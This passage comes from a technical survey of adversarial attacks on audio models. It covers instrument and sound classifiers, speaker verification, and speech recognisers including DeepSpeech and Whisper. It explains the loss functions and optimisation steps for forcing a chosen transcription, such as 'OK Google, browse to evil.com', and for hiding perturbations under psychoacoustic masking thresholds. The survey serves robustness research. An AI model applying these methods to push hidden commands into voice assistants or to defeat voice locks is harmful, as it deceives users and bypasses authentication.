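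### Attacks on the waveform

An attacker who perturbs the samples directly has neither problem, because any change to the samples is a change to a real sound. If s = g(x) is the spectrogram that the front end g computes from the recording x, the chain rule carries the gradient of the loss J back to the samples:

$$\nabla_x J=\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_s J$$

The budget then also applies to the recording itself. But there are more numbers to optimise, and each step has to run through the front end.

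Prinz and Flexer (2020), in *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, did this with a convolutional network that sorts clips into 12 classes, such as accordion, gong and female singing. They had 799 clips, mostly of isolated notes, single instruments or singing voices, which offer fewer places to hide a perturbation than a full band does. The network classified 83.5% of the 200 validation clips correctly. For their targeted attacks, they adapted Carlini and Wagner's method for speech recognisers by replacing the CTC loss with the cross-entropy L, which is minus the logarithm of the target label's probability. The attack minimises

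$$\|\delta\|_2^2+\alpha\,L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)$$

where α sets how much reaching the target t counts against keeping δ small. A "multi-scale" version replaces the norm with the difference between the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings, computed with six frame lengths.

Each attack was run with many parameter settings, and the reported setting was the one with the highest mean SNR among those that fooled the classifier on at least 180 of the 200 clips. No setting of the one-step attack fooled it on more than 179.

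| Attack | Clips fooled, of 200 | Accuracy afterwards | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | 179 | 13.0% | −24.8 dB |
| Projected gradient descent, untargeted | 191 | 2.6% | 16.5 dB |
| Adapted Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 180 | 9.4% | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale version, targeted | 196 | 2.4% | 39.5 dB |

At an SNR of −24.8 dB, the perturbation is far louder than the instrument, so the one-step result is hardly an adversarial example. The targeted attacks reached an SNR of about 40 dB, where the perturbation was inaudible or sounded like faint high-frequency noise. White noise at a similar level reduced accuracy only to 79%. The choice of target hardly limited these attacks. Accordion was one of the hardest classes to reach, yet the adapted attack made the classifier label all but four clips as accordion, at a mean SNR of 37 dB.

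Prinz and Flexer chose the settings on the same 200 clips, so the figures probably overstate the attacks' performance a little. In an extreme case of the problem with averaging over successes, one setting they tried for the multi-scale attack had a mean SNR of 64 dB but succeeded on only three clips.

Subramanian and colleagues attacked five networks that sort everyday sounds into 41 classes, with test accuracies between 81% and 90%. Four of the networks take log-mel spectrograms and one takes raw audio. On 246 clips, white noise at an SNR of 20 dB changed the label in 21% of cases, and the one-step attack at the same SNR changed it in only 31%. Two iterative methods from image research, DeepFool and an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, fooled every network on at least 98% of the clips, at mean SNRs between 42 and 56 dB. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and takes the shortest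 step to a different label.

Subramanian and colleagues expected similar sounds to be easier to confuse, but found no such pattern. In their targeted tests with the L-BFGS optimiser, changing a cello's label to violin took a perturbation at 57 dB, and changing it to snare drum took one at 56 dB. The untargeted DeepFool attack changed the labels of a disproportionate number of clips to "tearing". Prinz and Flexer went further, concluding from their own results that the instrument classifier must rely on some confounding factor instead of the instrument's sound. As with genre, the attacks show only that something other than the audible character of the sound can decide the label. The network may still use that character on ordinary recordings.

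### Recognising speakers

Speaker identification from a fixed list of names is ordinary classification. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Jati, Hsu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of clean English speech. They attacked the waveform with full access to the network. All their attacks were untargeted, so any of the other 250 names counted as a success. Most attacks changed each sample by at most 0.002, which is about 66 steps of 16-bit audio if samples run from −1 to 1.

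At an SNR of around 30 dB, the one-step method cut accuracy from 94% to 25%, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent cut it to 0%. According to the team, the 100-step attack still brought accuracy to 0% at 40 dB, where the altered recordings scored more than 4 out of 4.5 on an automatic measure of telephone speech quality. The earlier Carlini and Wagner attack, with a Euclidean norm, also reached 0%, at an SNR of around 75 dB. For speech with an RMS value of 2,000 quantisation steps, that perturbation is only 0.36 of a step, so, like the very quiet ones in Section 2, it might not survive rounding to 16 bits.

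Speaker verification has a different output, because the system checks a recording against one claimed identity. In the design that *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes, a network reduces each recording to a vector, called an embedding. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the speaker's enrolment recording, $x_e$, and that of the new recording. The system accepts the speaker if the score S reaches a threshold τ. An impostor whose recording x scores below τ therefore needs a perturbation that satisfies

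$$S(x_e,\,x+\delta)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

To fool an identification system, an attacker only has to change which speaker scores highest, whereas fooling a verification system requires raising one particular speaker's score to a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an attack raises the target speaker's score from 0.10 to 0.45. If every other enrolled speaker scores less than 0.45, an identification system would name the target speaker, but a verification system would still reject the attacker. Some systems combine the two tasks by naming the best match only if its score is high enough, so an attacker who wants to pass for a particular speaker has to meet both conditions.

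An attacker with access to the gradients can increase S directly and stop as soon as it passes τ. An attacker without that access may not know τ, so the query attack in *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) has to estimate it. Operators commonly set τ at the point where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers, as *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) describes. A higher threshold would force the attacker to raise S further, but it would also lock out more genuine users.

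Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, count every attack on verification as targeted because there is only one possible wrong answer. But an impostor who wants to be accepted and a speaker who wants to avoid a match need opposite errors, and overall accuracy combines the two. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore also reports how often the system wrongly accepted someone. In its white-box test on the YOHO speech collection, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 37.5% and the rate of wrongful acceptances rose from 4.88% to 94.63%, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025). The rise in wrongful acceptances is more alarming for a voice lock. However, the attack altered the network's input features, so these numbers do not show how well it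 would work on a waveform.

### One label against a whole sentence

A targeted attack on a transcription has to control the output across all the frames of a clip. At DeepSpeech's 50 frames per second, a five-second clip has 250 frames, and a single stray letter can spoil the result. A classifier gives one answer for the whole clip. If it averages over time, as the genre classifiers did, the attacker can concentrate on the frames that are easiest to change. Prinz and Flexer's network takes the maximum over time instead, so changing one short stretch could be enough. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can also accept whichever wrong label is closest.

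The sizes of the perturbations fit this explanation. Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 dB for whole phrases corresponds roughly to an SNR of 25 dB, assuming a crest factor of 18 dB for the speech and 12 dB for a noise-like perturbation. The best attacks on instrument and sound-event classifiers succeeded at SNRs of 40 to 56 dB, with perturbations about 5 to 35 times smaller in amplitude. The comparison is only rough, because the recordings and networks also differ.

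A convolutional network resisted a 2015 attack by Kereliuk and colleagues better than a simpler network did, more likely because the attack was weak than because convolutional networks are generally harder to fool. When they removed the limit on the perturbation and tried to make every answer wrong, the simpler network on Latin music was right only 3% of the time, at a mean SNR of 38 dB. The convolutional network was still right 21% of the time, and the successful perturbations had a mean SNR of about 10 dB. Later attacks fooled convolutional networks almost every time with far quieter perturbations.

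The input representation may matter more. Subramanian and colleagues used two versions of one architecture, and DeepFool needed a louder perturbation for the version with raw audio (42 dB) than for the one with log-mel input (55 dB). One possible reason is that the logarithm turns a tiny absolute change in a nearly silent band into a large change in the features. The advantage for raw audio is modest, since the comparison covers only one such pair of networks and the attack almost always succeeded on both.

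Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, compared three kinds of spectrogram on one architecture. On the smallest of their three datasets, the strongest attack needed about 1,100 to 1,500 gradient computations per batch for MFCCs, 1,400 to 2,000 for ordinary Fourier spectrograms and 4,200 to 4,400 for wavelet spectrograms, which use short wave-shaped functions in place of sine waves. Wavelets made the attacks take more computation, but the attacks still succeeded most of the time. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report that more accurate models are easier to fool. That roughly fits their comparisons between models using the same representation, but on this dataset the wavelet model was the most accurate and among the hardest to fool.

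Whether an attack transfers to another network seems to depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. At most 10% of the adversarial examples transferred between Subramanian and colleagues' networks, and almost none worked on the raw-audio network. Jati and colleagues saw much more transfer with perturbations at about 30 dB. Examples computed on a larger network cut the smaller one's accuracy from 98% to 8%, and examples computed on the smaller network cut the larger one's from 87% to 36%. Differences in architecture and task may contribute, but DeepFool in particular stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples have little margin to fool a network with slightly different boundaries.

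Work from 2025 on speaker verification does not change these conclusions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses the same threshold condition and also applies it to recordings played through the air. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* still describes neural speaker models as fragile under white-box attack. It remains unclear how well newer classifiers of music and everyday sounds would withstand attacks, since most of the evidence on music and sound classifiers comes from small networks trained between 2015 and 2022.

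## Attacks that force a chosen transcription

An attacker can make a classifier output "violin" by raising the probability of one label. A speech recogniser has no single label for "open the front door", so the attacker has to work out which characters or tokens to make more probable, and in which order.

In a CTC recogniser such as DeepSpeech, many strings of frame symbols give the same text. With the blank written as a hyphen, "ll-oo-ck" and "-l-o-cck" both become "lock", so the attacker has no fixed symbol to aim for in each frame. Beam search also makes the attack harder because it has no gradient to follow. Abdullah and colleagues explain that the attacker must find a smooth substitute for the search or, at worst, use brute force. They add that in recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next, the gradient has to pass back through every time step and can vanish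 or explode.

### The CTC loss on three frames

The CTC loss is a smooth substitute of this kind, and it falls as the chosen text becomes more probable. Suppose a recogniser knows only the letters a and b and the blank, and gives these probabilities for a clip of three frames:

| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

There are 27 possible strings of three symbols. Five of them turn into "ab" after merging repeats and deleting blanks. These are the alignments of "ab", and the probability of each is the product of its three entries in the table:

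| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.072 |
| abb | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.072 |
| -ab | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.036 |
| a-b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.096 |
| ab- | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.090 |

Together they give "ab" a probability of 0.366, and the CTC loss is −ln 0.366, or about 1.005. In general, if $p_i(k)$ is the probability of symbol k in frame i and Π(t) is the set of alignments of the text t,

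$$\mathrm{CTC}(x,t)=-\ln\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\;\prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

"ab" is the most probable text here, ahead of "a", whose six alignments have a total probability of 0.294. Greedy decoding still outputs "a", because the most likely symbols in the three frames are a, blank and blank. If an attacker alters the sound so that in the last frame the probability of b rises to 0.5 and that of the blank falls to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.875 and greedy decoding now outputs "ab".

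A real clip has too many alignments to list. A phrase of 15 characters without doubled letters has about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them over the 50 frames of one second. Software instead computes the sum by moving through the frames and adding together the probabilities of all paths that have reached the same point in the phrase. The result is smooth in every $p_i(k)$, so an attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the audio samples.

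### Houdini and targets that sound alike

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a recogniser based on DeepSpeech 2, the successor to DeepSpeech. They doubted that the CTC loss was a good guide for an attacker, because it is only loosely related to the WER, which is what an attacker usually wants to raise. The WER itself has no useful gradient, since it counts whole words. They therefore multiplied it by a smooth factor:

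$$\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\big]\cdot E(\hat y,y)$$

Here y is the correct text, ŷ the text that the recogniser outputs, g the score of a text, and E the error, such as the WER. The first factor is the probability that a random draw γ from a normal distribution exceeds the score of y minus the score of ŷ. As the score of ŷ rises above that of y, this probability approaches 1 and the product approaches the true error. The attack follows the gradient of this factor, scaled by E.

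On 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings, this loss did more damage than the CTC loss at every perturbation size the team tried. At the smallest size, the WER against the original text was 2.3 times as high as with the CTC loss.

For a targeted attack, Cisse and colleagues replaced y with the desired text and changed the recording step by step to bring the output closer to that text. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they chose the similar-sounding target "a green thank saint frenzier", and the recogniser output "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". This output had clearly moved towards the target, but it would count as a failure under the exact-match rule. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the output was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech recognisers than on the vision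 systems they had also attacked.

They did not explain why distant targets failed. One possible reason is the score g, which they describe as a sum over all paths to a text. If they used the probability itself, an unrelated sentence would have a score and gradient close to zero. The attack would then mostly lower the score of the current transcript, which makes the output wrong but hardly moves it towards the target. The logarithm in the CTC loss avoids this, because a rise in the target's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁹ lowers the loss as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

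### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner went back to the CTC loss. Ideally, they wanted the quietest perturbation that makes the recogniser output the target t exactly:

$$\text{minimise }\ \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for the smallest change to a recording that would make a speech recogniser output a chosen text. Gradient descent can't use that condition directly, because a recording either meets it or doesn't. They replaced it with the CTC loss, which falls as the target text becomes more probable, and minimised the distortion plus this loss multiplied by a constant c. A loss of zero would guarantee the target text, but the decoder usually outputs it long before the loss gets that low, so the attack may add more distortion than it needs.

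The relative peak level dBx(δ) caused trouble as well, because attacks that minimise a maximum often oscillate around a solution without settling. The team therefore minimised the squared Euclidean norm and turned the peak into a limit τ:

$$\text{minimise }\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\mathrm{CTC}(x+\delta,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

They started with a τ large enough for the attack to find a solution. Each time it found one, they lowered τ and continued from there, until it found no more. The final τ is the quietest level this search reached, and a better search might reach a quieter one.

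They computed the gradient by differentiating the whole chain, from the CTC loss back through the network and the MFCC computation to the samples. They updated all samples of the recording together, whereas the earlier attack on Sphinx worked frame by frame. The new attack ran for up to 5,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and took about an hour per recording on one graphics card. Running ten at once cut this to a few minutes each.

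The test used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong transcriptions for each. DeepSpeech output the exact target in all 1,000 cases, and the mean level of the perturbation was −31 dB. The targets could be unrelated to the speech, a case in which Cisse and colleagues had failed. A target only had to be theoretically reachable, so it could not have more characters than the clip had frames.

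The attack reached its 100% success rate without a fixed limit on the perturbation's level, so a difficult pair of clip and target led to a louder perturbation instead of a failure. Since the levels varied widely around the mean, a strict limit of −31 dB might have turned about half of the successes into failures.

Each additional character in the target transcription required about 0.1 dB more distortion. A longer phrase in the original recording made the attack easier, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

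### Leaving finished characters alone

The CTC loss continues to fall after the decoder has output the target. In the three-frame example, greedy decoding gives "ab" at a loss of 0.875, and an optimiser could lower the loss further by raising the probability of "a" in the first frame. That would add distortion without changing the transcription.

Carlini and Wagner added a second stage to stop this. They took the most likely symbol in each frame of the first-stage result, which gave them one alignment π, and kept it fixed. The loss for frame i became

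$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{k\ne\pi_i}p_i(k)-p_i(\pi_i),\;0\Big)$$

which is zero as soon as the desired symbol is ahead of all others. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward the wrong symbols.) They also gave each frame its own constant:

$$\text{minimise }\ \|\delta\|_2^2+\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant for the whole phrase would have to be large enough for the hardest. Separate constants let the attack use smaller values for the rest.

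The second stage lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which reduces its peak amplitude by more than half. But the result is reliable only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but didn't match the target exactly. The three-frame example shows how this can happen. If the target is "a" and the fixed alignment is "a--", the loss is zero in every frame and greedy decoding outputs "a", but a decoder that adds up alignments would choose "ab", by 0.366 to 0.294. The −31 dB figure is therefore the relevant one for a recogniser with beam search.

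### Music, silence and 50 characters a second

The same method worked on harder and easier tasks, at very different levels:

| Task | Mean dBx(δ) | Peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech into another phrase | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, for greedy decoding only | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music into a phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Audio into text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
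| Speech into an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The music clips were five seconds long and contained no speech. The attack needed 20,000 steps on them, four times the earlier maximum, and a perturbation more than three times as large relative to the recording. Music presumably contains fewer sounds that the recogniser already partly matches to letters.

DeepSpeech can output at most fifty characters a second, one for each frame. A ten-second clip could yield 500 characters, several times as much as anyone says in that time. Text of this maximum length leaves no room for blanks or for letters that last several frames, so it has only one alignment, and the attacker can use the frame-by-frame loss from the start. Such text cannot contain a doubled letter, because the two letters would need a blank between them.

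Removing speech from the transcript was the easiest task. Carlini and Wagner counted any mixture of spaces and blanks as silence, so the attack could push each frame towards whichever was closer. They use this result to explain why longer recordings make better starting points. An attacker can mute unneeded sounds and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target, whereas with a short recording the perturbation has to supply the missing characters.

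All of these results are for audio files fed directly into the recogniser. Even light random noise stopped the recogniser from producing the target text, unless the attacker had designed the perturbation to withstand it.

### Why one gradient step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method can make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, but Carlini and Wagner found it ineffective for targeted attacks. They compared the CTC loss for the target along two paths from the same recording, one in the fast gradient sign direction and the other towards an adversarial example they had already computed. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient sign path, but then levelled off far too high, while the other path eventually reached the target. The transcript matched the target only when the loss was below 10, which means the target's probability was above about 1 in 22,000.

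The MFCC computation and the many recurrent steps make the loss nonlinear in the audio, so the best direction changes as the perturbation grows. A change that turns one character into another also alters what the network passes on to later frames, and the gradient at the starting point does not account for that. An untargeted attack can tolerate this error because almost any large departure from the correct text is enough, but a targeted attack must produce one particular text, so it has to recompute the gradient many times.

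Carlini and Wagner took the failure of targeted one-step attacks on DeepSpeech as preliminary evidence that adversarial examples in audio have different properties from those in images. But the early one-step result on images was untargeted, and untargeted one-step attacks also worked on DeepSpeech, so the comparison does not clearly show a difference.

### Changing the loss for attention-based recognisers

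An attention-based encoder-decoder has no frame-by-frame symbols to align, so the attacker replaces the CTC loss with the cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the target:

$$L(x+\delta,t)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p\big(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,x+\delta\big)$$

Each term measures how improbable the i-th target token is, given that the decoder has already produced the target tokens before it. The rest of the attack can stay the same. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses cross-entropy for attention models, the CTC loss for CTC models and a transducer loss for transducers. In its experiments with a single perturbation for many recordings, the attention model's weights concentrated on the beginning of the clip, where the perturbation was. The decoder produced the target and then an end marker, and the rest of the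 speech had no effect.

Qin and colleagues attacked a Lingvo recogniser with recurrent layers in both encoder and decoder by minimising the cross-entropy loss for the target transcription. They used projected gradient descent and gradually tightened the limit on the perturbation's size, as Carlini and Wagner had done, before the stage that hid the perturbation beneath the speech. For each of 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, the target was the transcription of another recording of about the same length, because they considered it unrealistic to get 20 words out of a 10-word clip. The recogniser output all 1,000 targets exactly, though it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error. The team also tried Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings, and it succeeded on all of them.

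Transformers have since replaced most recurrent networks in speech recognition. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, included one in their targeted attacks, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared seven recognisers trained on LibriSpeech. Three of the seven were versions of wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer that first learns from speech without transcripts. They ran the 2018 attack on 100 recordings for up to 5,000 steps each:

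| Recogniser | Exact matches with the target | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| Recurrent CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 100% | 32 to 35 dB |

The newer designs were easier to attack. All five Transformers needed less distortion than DeepSpeech, whose −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of about 25 dB by the rough conversion used earlier. Under untargeted attacks, however, Transformers were harder to fool than recurrent networks, and Olivier and Raj could not readily explain the difference. The 66% for the recurrent encoder-decoder is also odd, given the perfect score against Lingvo, which has a similar design. It may reflect the attack's settings more than the recogniser.

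The test somewhat favoured the attacker. Olivier and Raj used whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the original text. The recognisers also ran without a separate language model, and such a model might have made some unlikely targets harder to reach.

### Whisper

Whisper was trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech and works well in ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether this also protects it from adversarial examples in *There is more than one kind of robustness*.

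The 2018 attack had trouble with Whisper at first. When they looked into it, they found that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target. This fits the way the cross-entropy works. The loss for each later token assumes that the earlier target tokens are already in place, so a wrong first token can make progress on the others useless. Olivier and Raj gave the first token extra weight. If $L_i$ is the loss for the i-th of n tokens, their attack minimises

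$$\frac{1}{n+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)L_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}L_i\Big]$$

together with the squared norm of the perturbation. They set λ to 1, so the first token counts twice.

They ran this attack on 17 LibriSpeech recordings for each version of Whisper, always with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". One recording took about 25 minutes with the medium-sized model. As counts out of 17, the success rates were:

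| Size | English-only: exact matches | SNR | Multilingual: exact matches | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 | 41.3 dB | 14 | 36.6 dB |
| Base | 17 | 38.7 dB | 13 | 35.1 dB |
| Small | 14 | 40.0 dB | 9 | 32.0 dB |
| Medium | 13 | 40.5 dB | 11 | 29.5 dB |
| Large | – | – | 14 | 26.6 dB |

For comparison, an attack on a Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech succeeded on all 17 recordings at 37 dB. Whisper is thus a little harder to control than a recogniser trained on far less data, but every version of Whisper output the attacker's sentence for at least half of the recordings.

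Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help against targeted attacks. Attacks on the multilingual models did need louder perturbations, and the loudness needed rose with model size. The success rates are weaker evidence, because a single recording changes them by six percentage points, and the largest model failed less often than the small and medium ones. The figures are also inconsistent, because the paper counts an attack as successful only if the SNR is above 30 dB, yet the successful attacks on the two largest multilingual models average below that.

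For the English-only models, the attack may have stopped before finding the quietest perturbation that would work. It began with a limit corresponding to an average SNR of 15 dB and multiplied the limit by 0.7 after each success, at most eight times. Eight reductions raise the SNR by about 25 dB, to roughly the 40 dB reported for these models.

Whisper's tolerance of noise gave it little protection against untargeted attacks on 75 recordings. White noise as loud as the speech raised the large Whisper model's word error rate against the original text from 1.6% to 32.6%. An adversarial perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB, with one ten-thousandth of the speech's power, raised it to 34.1%. A Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech did much worse with white noise than the similarly sized small multilingual Whisper, but about as well under this attack.

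The multilingual models can also be attacked through language identification, an ordinary classification step that they perform before transcribing. Olivier and Raj needed only 30 gradient steps at an SNR of 45 dB to make the medium-sized model choose a wrong language. The WER then rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the spoken language and the wrongly chosen one. The WER rose less for English and Italian, by 16 to 60 percentage points. Changing the language label causes most of the damage, but it does not let the attacker choose the transcribed words.

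### Newer recognisers and the 2018 result

The basic method is still in use. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) used it to test defences, as one of the most successful targeted attacks on audio. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) minimised the same CTC loss against wav2vec 2.0, with additions for playback through a loudspeaker. The transcription matched the target exactly in at most four of ten playings.

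Work on Whisper has mostly turned to other goals. Wong (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studies attacks that suppress its output, a modern counterpart of turning speech into silence. In an encoder-decoder, a very short target is enough, because the transcript ends as soon as the decoder produces its end marker. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) caused substantial transcription errors in Whisper by altering speech features and rebuilding the sound from them, while people who transcribed the result had a word error rate of only 5.47%. This attack is untargeted, so it shows that Whisper is still easy to mislead, but not that an attacker can choose the words.

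Several teams have reproduced the 2018 finding on different CTC recognisers and encoder-decoders trained on LibriSpeech, with full sentences as targets and success rates at or near 100%. The evidence for Whisper covers only one target sentence and 17 recordings, and the attack had to be adapted before it worked. Success against one design is also weak evidence of success against another. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations computed on CTC models left the WER of Whisper-small within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Those attackers had no access to Whisper's weights, and the paper does not establish how much more they could achieve with access.

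## Hiding a perturbation beneath louder sound

An attacker can estimate how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before a person notices it, and keep the perturbation below that level. Unlike a limit on the perturbation's peak, this level, called the masking threshold, takes into account the louder sound that covers the perturbation. MP3 encoders use similar estimates to decide which parts of a recording they can store less accurately. The attack works because sounds that louder ones hide from a listener still affect a recogniser's features.

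### What people cannot hear

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person can hear a tone when nothing else is playing. Qin and colleagues approximate it, in decibels of sound pressure, as

$$\mathrm{ATH}(f)=3.64\Big(\tfrac{f}{1000}\Big)^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6\left(\frac{f}{1000}-3.3\right)^2}+10^{-3}\Big(\tfrac{f}{1000}\Big)^4$$

with f in Hz. This gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive.

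A loud sound raises the hearing threshold for other sounds near it in frequency, an effect known as frequency masking. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) gives the example of a 50 dB tone at 840 Hz, which hides a 32 dB tone at 850 Hz. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides quieter ones that come up to about 20 milliseconds before it or 100 to 200 milliseconds after it.

Masking follows the Bark scale, which, like the mel scale, spreads out the low frequencies. It divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 bands:

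$$b(f)=13\arctan\!\Big(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\Big)+3.5\arctan\!\Big(\Big(\frac{f}{7500}\Big)^2\Big)$$

One Bark is about 160 Hz wide around 1,000 Hz and nearly 900 Hz wide around 5,000 Hz.

### Computing a masking threshold

Qin and colleagues first compute a short-time spectrum by cutting the recording into frames of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds at 16 kHz), with a new frame every 32 milliseconds, and calculating the power at 1,025 frequencies in each frame. Playback volume can't be determined from an audio file, so they assume one by assigning 96 dB to the strongest frequency.

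The software then finds the maskers. A frequency counts as a masker if it is a local peak in the spectrum, lies above the threshold in quiet and is the strongest within half a Bark. The software adds the power of the two neighbouring frequencies to each masker's level.

Each masker then spreads its effect to other frequencies. For a masker with level P at position z on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of Δ Bark is

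$$T=P-6.025-0.275\,z+\begin{cases}27\,\Delta & \text{if }\Delta\le 0\\ \big(-27+0.37\max\{P-40,\,0\}\big)\,\Delta & \text{if }\Delta>0\end{cases}$$

For a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, z is about 8.5 and the formula gives these thresholds:

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 851 Hz | −1 Bark | 35 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 62 dB |
| 1,166 Hz | +1 Bark | 46 dB |
| 1,354 Hz | +2 Bark | 30 dB |

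A tone masks more sound above its own frequency than below it. As the tone gets louder, the masking threshold falls less steeply on the upper side, so the masking extends to higher frequencies.

Finally, the software adds up the power of all the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet:

$$\theta(f)=10\log_{10}\Big(10^{\mathrm{ATH}(f)/10}+\sum_j 10^{T_j(f)/10}\Big)$$

If two maskers each produce a threshold of 35 dB at some frequency, their combined threshold there is 38 dB. At frequencies no masker affects, θ is the threshold in quiet.

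Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds, such as an "s", hide more than tones do, so this simplification is conservative and sets the threshold lower than necessary. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) models tonal and noise-like maskers separately, as the original MPEG model does.

Leaving out temporal masking is also mostly cautious, except when a loud syllable starts near the end of a frame. Each frame gets a single threshold for its whole 128 milliseconds, so the syllable raises the threshold for the entire frame, although its masking reaches back only about 20 milliseconds. The overlap between frames limits the error, because the previous frame covers most of the same stretch with a much lower threshold.

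### Kaldi: choosing the timing and scaling the gradient

Schönherr and colleagues attacked a Kaldi hybrid recogniser trained on more than 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud. Its hidden Markov model can stay in each state for a shorter or longer time, so the attacker can choose where in the recording to place each target sound.

In the simplest version, the team divided the recording equally among the states of the target text. They then replaced this with forced alignment, a Kaldi function that finds the timing at which a given text best fits a given recording. The text is normally what the speaker said, but the team used the attacker's sentence, so the function matched the target sounds to the parts of the recording that were already closest to them. If it found no valid timing, the team used equal division.

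They took their thresholds from the MP3 model, with the loudest point in the recording at 95 dB, and computed them once. At each step of gradient descent, they calculated the room left at time t and frequency k,

$$\Phi(t,k)=H(t,k)-D(t,k)$$

where H is the threshold and D the level of the perturbation, which must be on the same scale. They added an allowance λ, set negative results to zero and rescaled everything to lie between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the gradient at each point by the result. A second factor, the threshold itself rescaled in the same way, steered the changes further towards places with loud sound.

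At the 851 Hz point, the threshold is 35 dB. A perturbation at 28 dB is 7 dB below the threshold, so it has 7 dB of room, or 27 dB with an allowance of 20 dB. At 42 dB it is 7 dB above the threshold, which leaves 13 dB of room with the allowance and none without it. With the allowance, the gradient passes about half as strongly at 42 dB as at 28 dB, and not at all at 55 dB.

The team tested the method on 70 recordings of speech, with 500 steps of gradient descent for each. Without thresholds or forced alignment, the word error rate against the target text was 1.43%. Adding thresholds with a 20 dB allowance raised it to 64.29%, and then adding forced alignment lowered it to 36.43%. Forced alignment also made the perturbation less audible by the team's own measure.

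A WER of 36% still means that more than one word in three is wrong. The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% comes from a different experiment with more favourable conditions. The team paired recordings with random target texts of at most six phonemes per second, checked the transcription every 100 steps and stopped at the first exact match, or after 5,000 steps. Of the 100 attempts at each setting, between two (speech with a 40 dB allowance) and nine (music with no allowance) failed. Even with no allowance, the attack therefore usually worked if the attacker could run enough steps, although Schönherr and colleagues advise against running many because each one adds some noise.

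### Why φ and SNR disagree

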